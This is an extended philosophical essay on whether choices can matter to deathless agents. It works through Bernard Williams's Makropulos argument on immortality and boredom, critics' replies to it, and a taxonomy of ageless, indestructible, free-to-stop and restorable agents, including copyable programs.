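# Mortality, finitude and whether deathless agents can treat choices as significant

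## The question and four ways of being deathless

Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether an endless life would be good. A narrower question is whether choices could matter to someone living such a life, and several modern thinkers have doubted that they could. The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person who lived long enough would run out of reasons to go on. Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), made a person's relation to death central to being a person, though the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus read "death" in that account as having little to do with the end of a life. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), held that limited time shapes human values so deeply that there might be no decisions without it. These arguments are about people, but they also bear on any deathless agent, meaning one that has aims and makes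 choices and whose life has no fixed end, whether that agent is a god in Homer or a computer program.

Suppose a carer works nights in a country district. Two alarms go off within a minute of each other, in houses half an hour apart, and she is parked midway between them. Each patient needs help within about fifteen minutes. She drives to one house, and the patient in the other dies before she gets there. The choice was significant to her, in the sense that it mattered to her which way she turned, and she will probably think about it for years.

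Now suppose that the carer can never die, and knows it. Very little in the scene changes. The roads are just as long and the second patient still dies, so if something is missing, it is on the carer's side. Perhaps she risked nothing by driving fast on ice. Perhaps she gave up nothing by spending the night as she did, since her hours were unlimited. Or perhaps the memory matters less, because one night is about one ten-thousandth of a forty-year career and that share falls towards zero if the career never ends.

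Gorman (2022), in *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life*, argues for something close to that last suggestion, using the advice teachers give students considering graduate school in philosophy. The degree will take five to ten years with no clear job at the end, so students should go only if philosophy really matters to them. For immortal students this advice would lose much of its point, because even a disastrous choice would almost certainly fade within the larger story of their lives. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, comes close to the opposite view. An agent keeps missing out on a path not taken for as long as that path would have lasted, so regret can grow with time. Neither philosopher has evidence about how a very old mind would feel, and the carer's case fits neither view perfectly. The patient she failed to reach would have died within some decades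 anyway, so her loss does stop growing, but Gorman's argument gives no reason to think the death itself matters less.

The example also departs from the usual thought experiment. Ferrero assumes, for simplicity, that everyone is immortal and knows it, and Gorman's best case has the same setting. One immortal lover asks the other to commit for the rest of time. The other proposes to spend 2,000 years on something else first, since they will have infinitely many years together either way. It is hard to say what is wrong with this reply, but it works only because both lovers can wait. A carer with mortal patients cannot offer to come back in 2,000 years, so she faces deadlines however long she lives.

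### Two versions of the claim

The claim under test is that a choice has weight for an agent only if the agent's life is finite. Ferrero finds it plausible that mortality is enough to give choices their weight, but disputes that it is necessary. Death surely sharpens human decisions, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could give choices weight.

People who defend the claim mean one of two things by it. The psychological version is a prediction that a being that lived without end would sooner or later stop caring what it did. On the constitutive version, caring is by its nature something that only a finite being can do. An endless being might stay busy, make plans and feel something like enthusiasm, but none of it would count as caring.

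Martin Hägglund, a philosopher and literary critic, holds the constitutive view. Post45's *Bored As Hell* quotes him as holding that in an everlasting life we could never commit ourselves to anything, since "nothing that we do would make a difference for us". Scheffler leans the same way when he writes that to imagine immortality is to imagine an existence with "effectively, no human decisions", though elsewhere he says only that it is "at best unclear" how far values would guide such a life. Williams is harder to place. Readers usually take him to be predicting boredom, but *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something* presents him as holding that mortality underpins our ability to engage meaningfully with people and projects, which is closer to a claim about what engagement is.

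The difference affects what could settle the question. Facts about minds bear on the psychological version, and a single being that still cared after a million years would refute its universal form. It would refute little else. Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, points out that one exception leaves everybody else uncertain whether they too would be exceptional. Such a being would not refute the constitutive version, because the dispute there is over whether its behaviour amounts to caring. A coherent description of an endless life that contains real decisions would count against that version. Ferrero offers one, in which paths keep branching for ever and an agent who takes one branch permanently loses others. He calls it a conjecture and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

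The two versions also apply differently to non-human agents. Boredom may be peculiar to human minds, and a machine might lack it. But if the constitutive version is true, changing a machine's motives would not let it treat its choices as significant as long as its existence stayed endless.

Neither version is the claim that endless life would be bad. Ferrero separates the two issues, since an immortal might face real choices for ever even if every option were wretched. Much of the literature on Williams concerns whether one should want to live for ever, and answering that question does not settle whether the carer's decision on the road was a real one.

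### Four kinds of deathlessness

"Immortal" covers conditions that have little in common. In Greek myth, Tithonus received endless life without endless youth, and withered without dying, while other legendary beings stay young but can be killed. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher complains that people who debate life extension often talk past one another for this reason. He distinguishes three kinds of immortal life from ordinary life, and Ferrero draws nearly the same lines. Neither includes an agent that others can copy, which adds a fourth kind.

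An ageless agent, such as one of Tolkien's elves, does not wear out but can still die by accident or violence. Beglin calls immunity to ageing and disease "medical immortality", a term borrowed from the writer Stephen Cave. According to Danaher, most advocates of life extension hope either for this or for a life that they can end when they choose. Ferrero describes a similar case, the contingently immortal agent, who may live for ever given enough skill and luck.

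An ageless being with a constant 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year will live 2,000 years on average, and its chance of reaching 10,000 is about 0.7 per cent. Any constant risk, however small, makes death certain in the end. If p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second for a being that has survived the first, and so on, the chance of never dying is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… . Provided no single year is certain death, that product stays above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum. The sum is finite if the risk halves every century, but not if the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 1 in 2,000 in the second, 1 in 3,000 in the third and so on. So most ageless beings will eventually die, though at no fixed time.

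An indestructible agent cannot die, whatever happens and whatever it wants. The gods of Homer are the familiar example, and Danaher adds the souls in traditional pictures of heaven and hell, whose immortality is often involuntary. Beglin calls this condition "true immortality", and Gorman finds it the philosophically richest kind, provided the being knows about it. An indestructible carer could still break a leg or lose her friends. The limits of the category are not always clear. Beglin considers an immortal who can enter a permanent coma when things get bad, and remarks that this looks very much like death.

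Some agents can live indefinitely but are free to stop, so they have to choose to carry on. In Danaher's version, only the agent's own decision can end its life. The standard example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. She has kept herself alive to the age of 342 with an elixir, and dies after refusing another dose. She is a slightly imperfect example because she depends on a drug. Ferrero still groups her with those whose immortality is guaranteed, since she can count on living for as long as she chooses.

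A restorable agent can come to harm, but someone outside it can then put it back. For example, if a computer running a program burns, an operator who has saved a copy of the program's state can start it on another machine, losing only what happened since the last save. Unlike the other kinds of deathlessness, this also lets the operator undo injuries, memories and changes of heart. Suppose that the carer is restorable and crashes on the way to the first house. She is back at work the next morning with no memory of the night, but both patients are dead. Restoring an agent does not restore the world around it, unless the world is a simulation that the operator can rewind as well. Copying could remove the carer's dilemma, since two copies with two cars could have gone to both houses, but that would be because she could be in two places rather than because she was deathless.

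### What could make an end necessary

The arguments for the claim rely on four different mechanisms, and each reaches a different set of deathless agents.

Williams argues that a person with a settled character who lives long enough will exhaust the desires that gave them a reason to continue. Elina Makropulos lived only some three centuries longer than usual, and Beglin notes that for Williams boredom comes from living too long rather than from immortality as such. The argument therefore threatens ageless, indestructible and free-to-stop agents alike, although only the indestructible ones cannot escape by dying. It fits restorable agents less easily, since an operator could return them to a time before their desires faded.

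The mechanism Dreyfus found in Heidegger is the collapse of an identity, as when the way of living that made someone who they are stops making sense while the person lives on. A carer might outlive the practice of caring for the sick at home. Such a collapse doesn't require bodily death, so on its face the argument excludes none of the four kinds of deathless agent, and a being that lasts for millennia would seem more exposed to collapse than people are. Restoring an old version of the carer would bring back her skills and outlook, but not the practice in which they had a use.

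Scheffler's argument rests mainly on the scarcity of time, which means that whatever time an agent gives to one pursuit it takes from another. Only an agent whose time never runs short is clearly exempt. Danaher therefore reads the argument as aimed at the necessarily immortal, or indestructible, and thinks that some of it applies in a weaker form to agents who are ageless or free to stop. The arithmetic above supports him about the ageless, since a being that can expect to live 2,000 years still has to budget its time.

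Scheffler also relies on the claim that losses are final, and that danger and safety mean what they do because death is always possible and irreversible. This condition clearly applies to ageless agents. Ferrero observes that they may have more at stake than mortals, since an early death could deprive them of an unlimited future. Indestructible agents escape the condition in their own lives but can still lose other people. Restorable agents escape it most completely, at least where their operators keep good copies.

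Philosophers now ask this question about machines because of that last group. Dreyfus, a longtime critic of artificial intelligence, held that people acquire ethical skill by being involved in how things turn out, so that a good outcome pleases them and a bad one hurts. If only a finite life can give an agent that kind of stake, then a program that its operators can copy and restore will lack ethical skill however well it behaves. If something other than death can supply the stake, the objection to machines depends on whether they have that other thing.

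## Williams's argument that an endless life runs out of reasons

Williams first gave his argument in a lecture series about the immortality of the soul, and published it in 1973 as *The Makropulos case*. Earlier lecturers had mostly asked whether people are immortal. Williams assumed that they are not, and argued that this is a good thing. Yet he also thought that death is usually bad for the person who dies. He wanted to derive both conclusions from the same facts about human desire, so he discusses why death is bad before he turns to endless life.

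### Why death is an evil

Williams's opponent is Lucretius, the Roman poet who put the philosophy of Epicurus into verse. Lucretius argued that death is nothing to us, because a misfortune has to happen to someone and a dead person no longer exists. He added that putting death off gains nothing, since people are dead forever whether they die early or late. Williams thinks this second argument is wrong to compare how long people are dead, because what matters is the life they lose by dying early. If the good things in life are worth having at all, he argues, it is better to have more of them.

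Williams answers the argument that nobody is left to suffer the loss by taking the point of view of someone who is still alive and wants things. Anyone who wants something has, to that extent, a reason to resist whatever would prevent it, and death would prevent a great deal. Suppose the carer from the earlier example wants to open a night clinic in her district. She has a reason now to avoid dying before it opens. If she dies first, she will never know that it didn't open, but that doesn't cancel the reason she has while she is alive.

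An Epicurean can still object that every desire has an unstated condition, "if I am alive". Some plainly do. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016), gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes in one's nineties, should one get that far. Someone who dies at 60 has not missed out on this, because the desire applied only if they reached their nineties. Williams calls such desires conditional. If all desires were conditional, death would cancel them without frustrating any, and Lucretius would be right.

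Williams's counterexample is a person who rationally considers suicide because they expect some evil, such as a long illness, and decides to go on living. Some desire must have tipped the decision, and it cannot have been conditional on the person being alive, because whether to stay alive was what they were deciding. Williams calls this a categorical desire. The person in the example may have only just enough of it to go on. Happy people have many categorical desires and never seriously ask whether to carry on.

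A categorical desire also has to be more than a wish to avoid frustration. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with two-year-olds, who are very competitive but often refuse to play when they expect to lose. They want to avoid the feeling of losing, and not playing or being dead would achieve that as well as winning would. The wish to see the Grand Canyon is different, because losing the wish or dying would not fulfill it.

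The definition of a categorical desire as one that does not depend on being alive is a little too broad. Beglin, in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, gives the example of wanting certain injustices to be put right. That desire does not depend on being alive, but it can also be satisfied after one's death, since other people can put the injustices right. Similarly, the carer's wish that her patients get through the winter gives her a reason to live through it only insofar as she is the one who will reach them. Gorman avoids this difficulty by defining categorical desires as those that could complete the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can…".

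Williams thinks the desire to stay alive is probably not enough by itself to give a person a reason to go on living. He accepts that people have a drive to preserve themselves, and that humanity would wither if this drive were not stronger than the reasons people see for living. But a person who has asked whether to go on, and wants a reasoned answer, needs some further desire, even if it is only the desire that new desires of their own will arise and be satisfied. In most lives, no single desire provides the whole reason to go on. *Persons, Character and Morality*, a later essay by Williams, describes a network of projects and holds that life loses its meaning only when all or most of them are lost.

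### The woman who had been 42 for 300 years

If categorical desires make death bad, it seems that more life is better than less, and that someone who never aged should want to live for ever. Williams argues against this with the example of Elina Makropulos, a character in Čapek's 1922 play, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Her father was a court physician to the emperor Rudolf II, who wanted an elixir of life and, fearing poison, made the physician try it on his daughter first. She fell ill, recovered and fled with the formula. For three centuries she has worked as a singer, changing her name every generation but keeping the initials E.M.

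One dose of the formula lasts 300 years, and Elina's is wearing off when she comes to Prague to recover the formula from the family of a man she once loved. In the libretto, which Chandos' *The Makropulos Case* prints in Norman Tucker's English translation, she gets it by spending a night with its owner. The next morning he learns that his son, who was infatuated with her, has killed himself, and she goes on doing her hair. Once she has the formula, she finds that she does not want it. She finds no joy in earth or sky, and singing and silence are the same to her in the end. She offers the paper to a younger singer, who burns it.

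Williams says that Elina Makropulos is 342 and has been 42 for 300 years. In the libretto, she took the elixir at sixteen and gives her age first as 335 and later as 327. In both Williams's account and the opera, she refuses the elixir and dies. According to Chandos, Čapek's play leaves it uncertain whether she dies, and San Francisco Opera (2020) calls her death Janáček's most important invention.

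In Williams's view, Elina Makropulos's problem was how long she had been 42, not the age itself, which he thought an admirable one to be stuck at. Everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. She had accumulated memories, and her style had no doubt changed over the centuries, but she seems always to have been much the same sort of person.

The libretto fits his distinction between a drive to stay alive and a reason to. Elina goes to great lengths to get the formula because she has begun to age and is afraid. Once she has it, she wonders why she ever feared death. She also keeps her conditional desires to the end. On the morning of her suicide she orders an omelette and scolds the chambermaid for pulling her hair. A person in her state still makes choices and cares a little how they turn out, but she no longer has a reason to stay alive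 to make them. If Williams is right, choices about what to live for would be the first to lose their significance in an endless life, while small choices, such as what to eat, might keep theirs indefinitely.

### The argument in steps

Williams does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person has a reason to go on living only as long as she has categorical desires.
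2. An endless life is therefore worth wanting, for her, only if it meets two conditions. She must be the one who lives it. And the life, as she looks forward to it now, must bear some adequate relation to the aims she now has in wanting to survive.
3. If she keeps the same character for ever, only certain sorts of things can make sense to her, and given enough time they will all have happened. Her categorical desires will then die.
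4. If she takes on new characters without limit, either she is no longer the one living the life, or the life holds out nothing for her present aims.
5. If some activity absorbs her so fully that boredom cannot arise, she has lost the self whose interests the endless life should serve.
6. No other form of endless life remains.
7. So nobody with a human character has a reason to want to live for ever.

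The philosopher John Martin Fischer named the requirements in step 2 the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. He and others have objected that these conditions set a standard nobody applies to ordinary lives. Gorman replies that the conditions describe what a given person could ever come to want, and so set no special standard for immortals. Even if there are infinitely many worthwhile pursuits, a person who is free to take up Japanese or oil painting may be unable to take an interest in it. Someone who picks a pursuit only because she needs something to live for is like a plane passenger who cares about finding her seat only because she wants to get to London. Which pursuits can interest her for their own sake depends on who she already is and what she has already done.

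On this reading, step 3 depends on whether the total time that pursuits could hold a person's interest is finite. If she could come to care about 500 pursuits, and each could hold her interest for 40 years, they would last her 20,000 years. An endless life would outlast any finite number of pursuits of finite length. Even an endless supply of pursuits would not be enough if each lasted half as long as the one before, since 40 years, 20, 10 and so on add up to only 80. The total is infinite if a single pursuit can hold her interest for ever, which Gorman thinks is possible for some people, or if new ones keep coming that last as long as the old ones did. Nothing in the idea of a character rules out either case. Gorman proposes that Williams takes the limit to be a fact of human psychology, and Williams does say that he is arguing from facts about human desire and what a human life is.

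### The fixed character and its alternatives

Step 6 depends on Williams having considered every option. He starts with Elina's case, in which her character stays the same and her life goes on. If the same kinds of events keep happening to her, it is strange that she lets them, and after enough repetitions her relationships must come to seem inescapable. If different kinds of events happen, it is hard to see how her character could stay fixed through an endless series of very different experiences, unless they don't really affect her. In that case she must be detached and withdrawn, as she is.

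Some of Elina's isolation comes from having to hide her condition from people who will die. Williams doubts that making everyone immortal would help. He compares the result to a world of Bourbons, the French royal family said to have learned nothing and forgotten nothing. He also considers someone who is cold and withdrawn from the start. Such a person would mind endless life less, but the more he resembles Elina at the end, the less reason he has to want it.

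The Pomona College notes raise the question of why the person has to change at all, when new circumstances might be enough to keep her from getting bored. Williams's dilemma gives him an answer. New circumstances either change her or leave her as she was, in which case they cannot interest her for long. This answer depends on the assumption that anything able to hold her interest will eventually make her someone else. Yet ordinary people change a good deal between 20 and 70 without losing interest in their own futures. In *Persons, Character and Morality*, Williams concedes that someone might regain an interest in a remote future self if the picture included the series of changes leading there. Gradual change is the possibility he does least to rule out, and many of his critics start from it.

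Williams next considers a series of separate lives, as in some beliefs about rebirth. Most versions fail the identity condition, because nothing in them distinguishes being born again from the birth of somebody new. Even if some continuity of the body solved this, the person would still have to be able to look forward to the later life as something he wants. He might fear pain in it, since pain is unpleasant whatever one's character, but he has nothing else to judge it by. His present desires will no longer exist when that life begins, but if he sets them aside, he has no standpoint from which it could be good for him. Williams admits that this is the only alternative that would attract him if it made sense, because at any given point one would at least be living a life.

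Williams also considers an immortal who lives every sort of life and remembers each one in the next. He calls this the Teiresias model, after the seer of Greek myth who lived both as a man and as a woman. Williams objects that people have a character partly because they want some kinds of experience rather than others, and that their experiences then shape what they want. Someone who has taken in everything no longer has any particular outlook, and Williams concludes that he would end up as a phenomenon rather than a person.

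Philosophers have often hoped for an eternity of intellectual inquiry, which is engrossing, needs no further justification, and seems to offer endless new perspectives. For people with no taste for inquiry, this hope depends on some hidden real self that emerges at death. Williams doubts that inquiry would stay fulfilling even for those who love it if it were all they could do or conceive of doing, since its satisfactions depend on the person as well as the subject. A mathematician's pleasure in a proof may come partly from having stayed up late working on it, or from having beaten a rival.

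The inquirer also hopes to lose himself in the work, a phrase Williams takes literally. Spinoza held that a person is most free and most himself in pure thought, because nothing outside the thinking then determines it. Williams answers that people who want freedom want to exercise and develop their characters, not escape them. Someone who wanted only for the thinking to continue should be just as content if somebody else did it.

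### Boredom as a way of seeing

Williams describes the kind of boredom he cares about as "a reaction almost perceptual in character to the poverty of one's relation to the ...". He needs this claim because if boredom were only an unpleasant side effect of living long, a drug might remove it, and most of his argument would fail. On his account, a drug that removed the reaction would leave the relation as poor as before, and the person would merely stop noticing. He accepts that being bored can be a sign of not paying enough attention, but holds that not being bored can be one too. Stripping an immortal of any awareness of other times and possibilities could keep him content at every moment, but Williams does not count that as an improvement.

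Gorman separates this boredom from the everyday kind. A mathematician who cannot look at another equation after seven hours may feel that nothing is left in the subject, but she is mistaken and will be interested again tomorrow. In the boredom Williams has in mind, a person correctly finds that nothing could hold her interest. Gorman also rejects Jeremy Wisnewski's proposal that boredom in this sense is just the state of having no categorical desires. A sleeper who has never woken and has formed no desires would be in that state, but it would be odd to call her bored. Boredom is a feeling someone has in response to having no categorical desires left.

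On Beglin's interpretation, Williams's immortal is like a reader who still has a library full of unread books but can no longer relate to reading any of them as something that matters. People often picture the immortal instead as a reader who has finished every book. More books would help Gorman's immortal if they engaged her in new ways, but they would not help Beglin's.

However, neither version shows that an immortal would become bored. Perceptions can be wrong, and a severely depressed person may be as convinced as Elina that nothing is worth doing, even though the world still holds a great deal for them. To know that an immortal's boredom was accurate, one would need separate grounds for thinking that no possible interests remained, which have to come from step 3. The perceptual claim establishes only that, if step 3 is true, removing the boredom would not rescue endless life. By the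 same reasoning, a mind that never got bored would not refute Williams merely by being content.

Williams adds that boredom in eternity would have to be unthinkable, whereas in ordinary life it can be justified and worth enduring. A sentry gets cramp, but his duty may still be necessary. Someone on an endless watch would have to ask what campaign he was serving in. This gives some support to the attractiveness condition, because mortals can bear long dull stretches for the sake of something that comes afterward, and Elina has nothing left to bear them for. It doesn't follow that an immortal must be absorbed at every moment, though some critics read Williams that way.

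### The limits Williams sets

Williams begins by saying that death in a sense gives life its meaning, but he disagrees with existentialists who think the fear of death is what gives it meaning. In his account, desires give people reasons to live, and death benefits a person only if it comes before those desires run out. He thinks death tends to come either too early or too late, though a few lucky people die shortly before they would have had too much of themselves.

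Williams's argument therefore gives less support than it may seem to the view that choices matter only because life ends. Suppose that the carer had unknowingly swallowed the elixir at 30. At 40 she would have the same patients and the same plans for a clinic, and nothing in Williams's account makes her choices matter less than those of a colleague who will die at 80. Her choices would lose their significance only if she ran out of things she could care about, perhaps centuries later. So the essay's central argument supports the psychological version of the claim. Any support the essay gives the constitutive version comes from a further idea that Beglin finds in it, that commitments mean what they do against the background of a limited life.

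The argument also does not depend on pleasure. Williams ends with the Spanish writer Miguel de Unamuno, who wanted to live forever and said that even as a child he found hell less horrible than nothingness. Williams could not make sense of that preference, but he took from it that categorical desires can carry a person through great unhappiness. An immortal who was miserable but still had something to live for would not be a counterexample to his argument.

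Finally, Williams limits the claim to beings with a human character. He says Elina's fate did not depend on her particular traits, because it is "enough, almost, that she has a human character at all". The difficulty of describing a satisfying eternity arises for someone who has acquired "a character, interests, tastes, and impatiences" in the course of a finite life. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) likewise describes the debate as one about endless bodily life "as a human or humanoid being". Homer's gods might fit that description, but a program that has never had a body does not.

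### An agent that never had a finite life

The heroine of the opera is an awkward example here. She took the elixir at sixteen, before most of what formed her had happened, but nobody could yet tell whether it had worked, and she may well have spent decades expecting to die. If so, the belief that her life was limited shaped her character. An agent that knew from the beginning that it had no fixed end would not have had even that belief.

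Beglin explains why an earlier finite life might matter. People who commit to a marriage or a cause while their lives are limited choose it over others they will never have, and so come to stand for it. If they then become immortal and keep making commitments, each one becomes a smaller part of their lives, and they see the old ones lose their significance. Beglin compares this with the film *Her*, in which Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an artificially intelligent operating system, and then learns that she is also in love with 641 other people. He is crushed, perhaps because their relationship is less central to her life than to his.

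Beglin grants that the significance of commitments might work differently for immortals than for mortals, but doubts that this should comfort a mortal who is deciding whether to become immortal. The concession is more important for an agent that was never mortal. Such an agent has no earlier mortal commitments that could be diluted, and it never faces the choice that worries Beglin. His version of the argument therefore gives little reason to expect such an agent to become bored.

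The exhaustion version of the argument applies to any agent with a limited stock of possible interests that can each be used up, whether or not its past is finite. A program built to prove a fixed list of theorems would run out much sooner than Elina did. One built to keep a district's patients alive would not run out as long as there were patients, although Williams might ask whether it had any relation to its work beyond being permanently occupied with it. He has the same doubt about the eternal inquirer, but that doubt rests on the inquirer having had other interests he could lose. An agent that has had only one aim from the start gives up nothing by pursuing it.

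The attractiveness condition also fits such agents badly. It concerns a person who looks ahead and asks whether a longer life would serve her present aims. An agent that can stop, or that can die by accident, could ask the same question. An indestructible agent has no use for the answer, because it will go on living whatever it wants, and its categorical desires cannot give it a reason to avoid death. Those desires could still fade, and its choices might then matter less to it, but that would not depend on step 2.

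The remaining part of the argument links having a character to having a limited range of things that make sense to a person. Williams describes characters that people acquire by living finite lives, but he does not argue that this is the only way to acquire one. Showing that would require explaining why an agent with unlimited time could not come to prefer some things to others.

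## Replies to Williams and minds that do not get bored

Most of Williams's critics grant that a person needs categorical desires to have a reason to go on living, but deny that she must run out of them. If they are right, an endless life could always include choices about what to live for, not only trivial ones. The simplest reply requires only that the immortal keep enjoying herself.

### Pleasures that come back

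John Martin Fischer distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who swims the English Channel to prove that she can may not want to do it again, but most people who enjoy a good dinner will want another. The pleasures of food, music, sex and prayer return after a rest, so an immortal who spaced them out could look forward to them for ever. In support, *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin 2014) quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it.

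Sixty-two years is too short to test whether a pleasure can last for ever. If a weekly dinner halves a diner's appetite for such dinners, and a week's rest restores half of whatever is missing, her appetite before each dinner will settle at two-thirds of its original strength and stay there. But if each dinner also lowers the level to which her appetite can recover by one part in 100,000, she will lose about 4 per cent of it over 80 years, which she would hardly notice, and more than 99 per cent over 10,000 years. Fischer's argument requires people's appetites to recover as in the first case, and nobody has lived long enough to find out whether they do.

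Williams can reply that appetites are the wrong kind of desire. Elina Makropulos still wants her omelette on the morning she dies, but this gives her no reason to live another day. Gorman makes the related objection that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. A pursuit could prevent boredom for ever only if it kept requiring something different of the person.

Fischer's claim is modest enough to survive some of this. He imagines a comfortable life with good meals and music every week and great sex once a month, for ever. He agrees that it lacks love, achievement and helping others, but finds it implausible that the person living it would have no reason to prefer it to death. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, credits Connie Rosati with observing that the same thing can be the object of a conditional or a categorical desire, so good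 dinners may give some people a reason to live. That would be enough to refute the claim that nobody could have a reason to go on. It gives less support to the idea that choices would be significant, since tonight's order matters little to a diner who will have both the lamb and the fish many thousands of times.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin therefore add desires directed at things other than the agent's own experience. One example is the desire to practice medicine, since new viruses and bacteria keep emerging and there is no reason to expect doctors to get ahead of them for good. Another is the desire to read every interesting novel, since by the time an immortal finished the list, writers would have produced enough for a new one. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect their opponents of picturing life's projects as a library with a large but finite number of books. The philosopher Shelly Kagan,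 for instance, imagines an immortal who has seen billions of great works of art and got everything there is to get from them. They reply that this treats a painting as a container of information, a view that would be bizarre if applied to friends.

But new books would help Williams's immortal only if she could still take an interest in them, and the same goes for new diseases. Kagan's immortal admits that there are pictures he has never seen, but complains that they are not new in any way that can engage him afresh. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reasonably ask why anyone should believe that this would happen, but they have no evidence from very long-lived people either.

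### Losing interest and failing to start

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also argue that people who call immortality "necessarily boring" confuse different kinds of boredom. Elina suffers from what they call content-boredom, in which a person no longer has any project she cares about. A person with motivation-boredom still has such projects but cannot find the energy to act on them.

The second worry comes from writers other than Williams. Todd May, a philosopher who also drafted a couple of novels, observes that he had to give up one career for the other. An immortal could be a philosopher first and a novelist afterward. But she could always do something else before starting the novel, so she might never start it.

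Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer by distinguishing ageless people from indestructible ones. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that an ageless person would live 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident, so she could never be sure of having time for the novel later. An indestructible person could be sure of her own future, but she could still miss opportunities by waiting. The pyramids are crumbling, a child learns to walk only once, and a person in agony wants relief now. Ferrero, in his defence of immortality, adds that some paths close for good once an agent takes others.

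They also consider a person who could die but somehow knows that luck will always protect her. She has as much time as someone indestructible, but they suggest she might feel so fortunate that she wants to make the most of it. Even if she might also respond differently, this possibility is enough to counter the claim that someone with endless time would necessarily put everything off.

Williams could accept nearly all of this. Elina's trouble was that she lost interest, not that she put things off, and she lost interest even though she could have died in a fall from a horse at any time in three centuries. The distinction between kinds of immortality largely answers May's worry but does not solve the problem of content-boredom. It does show that an agent can escape one kind of boredom and still suffer the other. A program that starts every task as soon as it can would never dither, but we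 couldn't tell from this whether it cared how the task came out.

### Desires that die and revive

Jeremy Wisnewski concedes more to Williams than Fischer does. He allows that an immortal may use up all her categorical desires, but denies that this has to be permanent. Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, describes the two thought experiments Wisnewski relies on and rejects both.

In one example, Wisnewski imagines wanting to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After a little under a million years he succeeds, and with no other categorical desire left, he becomes bored. A few hundred years later somebody invents a new instrument and his desire revives. This could happen endlessly, so his life would keep a purpose despite some very bleak stretches.

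Burley objects that success would be hollow for a musician with a million years to practise. A basketball player an inch taller than his rivals can be proud of finishing as the league's top scorer, because an extra inch doesn't guarantee it. Gulliver can take very little pride in strolling past the tiny Lilliputians in a running race they have spent years training for. Burley thinks the musician, though he does have to practise, is closer to Gulliver.

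This objection works only against the competitive form of the desire. Burley himself accepts that mastering an instrument can be satisfying for its own sake, and Wisnewski could drop the mortal rivals from his story without losing the revival. Gorman's objection is harder to avoid. A person who wants to master every instrument must find something worth caring about in each one, so the inventors must keep producing instruments that differ in interesting ways. A guitar with twice as many strings might be different enough, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably wouldn't be, at least for someone who has already spent a million years on the others.

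If the musician hopes during a bleak stretch that somebody will invent a new instrument, he still has a categorical desire, because Williams counts even the wish to have new desires as something to live for. If he has no such hope, he has no reason to wait. An indestructible musician would still be there when the new instrument arrived, but one who was free to stop might choose to die first, as Elina did. Wisnewski's revivals of desire therefore help most when the agent cannot choose to die.

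Wisnewski's second thought experiment is about a desire to experience every possible bodily pleasure. Inventions such as film and virtual reality revive this desire. Burley replies that Wisnewski has switched from counting pleasures to counting ways of producing them. New machines might produce the same few sensations for ever, and Williams would expect an immortal to tire of those.

Gorman points out that forgetting could also revive a desire. A person who exhausted her interest in the piano and gave it up a thousand years ago might want to play again if she no longer remembered why she stopped. But an astute immortal would realise that she had probably taken up and dropped most of her current interests before, perhaps many times. Some people would find this so futile that they lost interest again, and others wouldn't mind.

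### How much depends on the person

Rosati takes such differences between people to be the main point. In a passage that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, she writes that we all know people who find nearly everything interesting and others who are content with what seems very little. Having a human character limits what can interest a person, but whether she ends up like Elina would then depend on her particular character and circumstances. The philosopher Aaron Smuts adds that her desires could change gradually. She could form new ones before the old ones lapsed, so that some always persisted.

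Williams would invoke his identity condition against this, but Mitchell-Yellin argues that it leads to a dilemma. Williams appears to hold that someone remains the same person only if she keeps some of her categorical desires. If all of Elina's have died, the woman who refuses the elixir is not Elina, and Elina never got bored. If some survive but no longer move her, then having a categorical desire is not enough to move her, and something else must explain why a person identifies with some of her desires and not others.

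Mitchell-Yellin proposes that values could sustain an immortal's interest in life and keep her recognisably the same person. Someone who wants a watch should stop wanting it once she has it, but if she values the watch, she goes on valuing it, looks after it and minds when it gets scratched. Repeated satisfaction is therefore less of a threat than Williams supposed, and the greater threat is that the valued thing will disappear. To support the claim about identity, he cites a 2014 study in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance after forty years. Respondents were more likely to judge that the acquaintance had become a different person after a change in moral traits than after a change in memory or preferences. The study concerns how people judge identity, and they may be wrong about what it consists in. Still, if values are what has to persist,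 an immortal could replace most of her projects and remain recognisably herself.

Gorman defends Williams's framework but rejects his conclusion that everyone would eventually become permanently bored. Two sorts of desire look inexhaustible. One is the wish to paint one's best painting yet, which returns with a higher standard each time it is satisfied. The other is the wish to do a good deed every day, which lasts because the world and its needs keep changing. People who have such a desire, or can acquire one they identify with, might live forever without becoming permanently bored. So might people who don't mind repeating projects they have exhausted and forgotten. Many others would find an endless life unbearable.

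Gorman is cautious because mortals can't tell whether endless life would bore them. Gorman reports Larry Temkin's observation that philosophers who hope to live for ever tend to think that boredom might affect others but not them. Frances Kamm told him that she never tires of art museums, and Derek Parfit that he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*. They may have been right, but each had only some decades of evidence.

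The choice looks even worse as a gamble. If an endless engaged life is worth plus infinity, an endless bored one minus infinity and an ordinary life 100, then any chance of both endless outcomes makes the expected value of taking the elixir infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Gorman concludes that one should proceed very cautiously. But these infinities apply only to someone who couldn't stop. Someone who could refuse the next dose, as Elina did, risks a period of boredom followed by a death they would have faced anyway.

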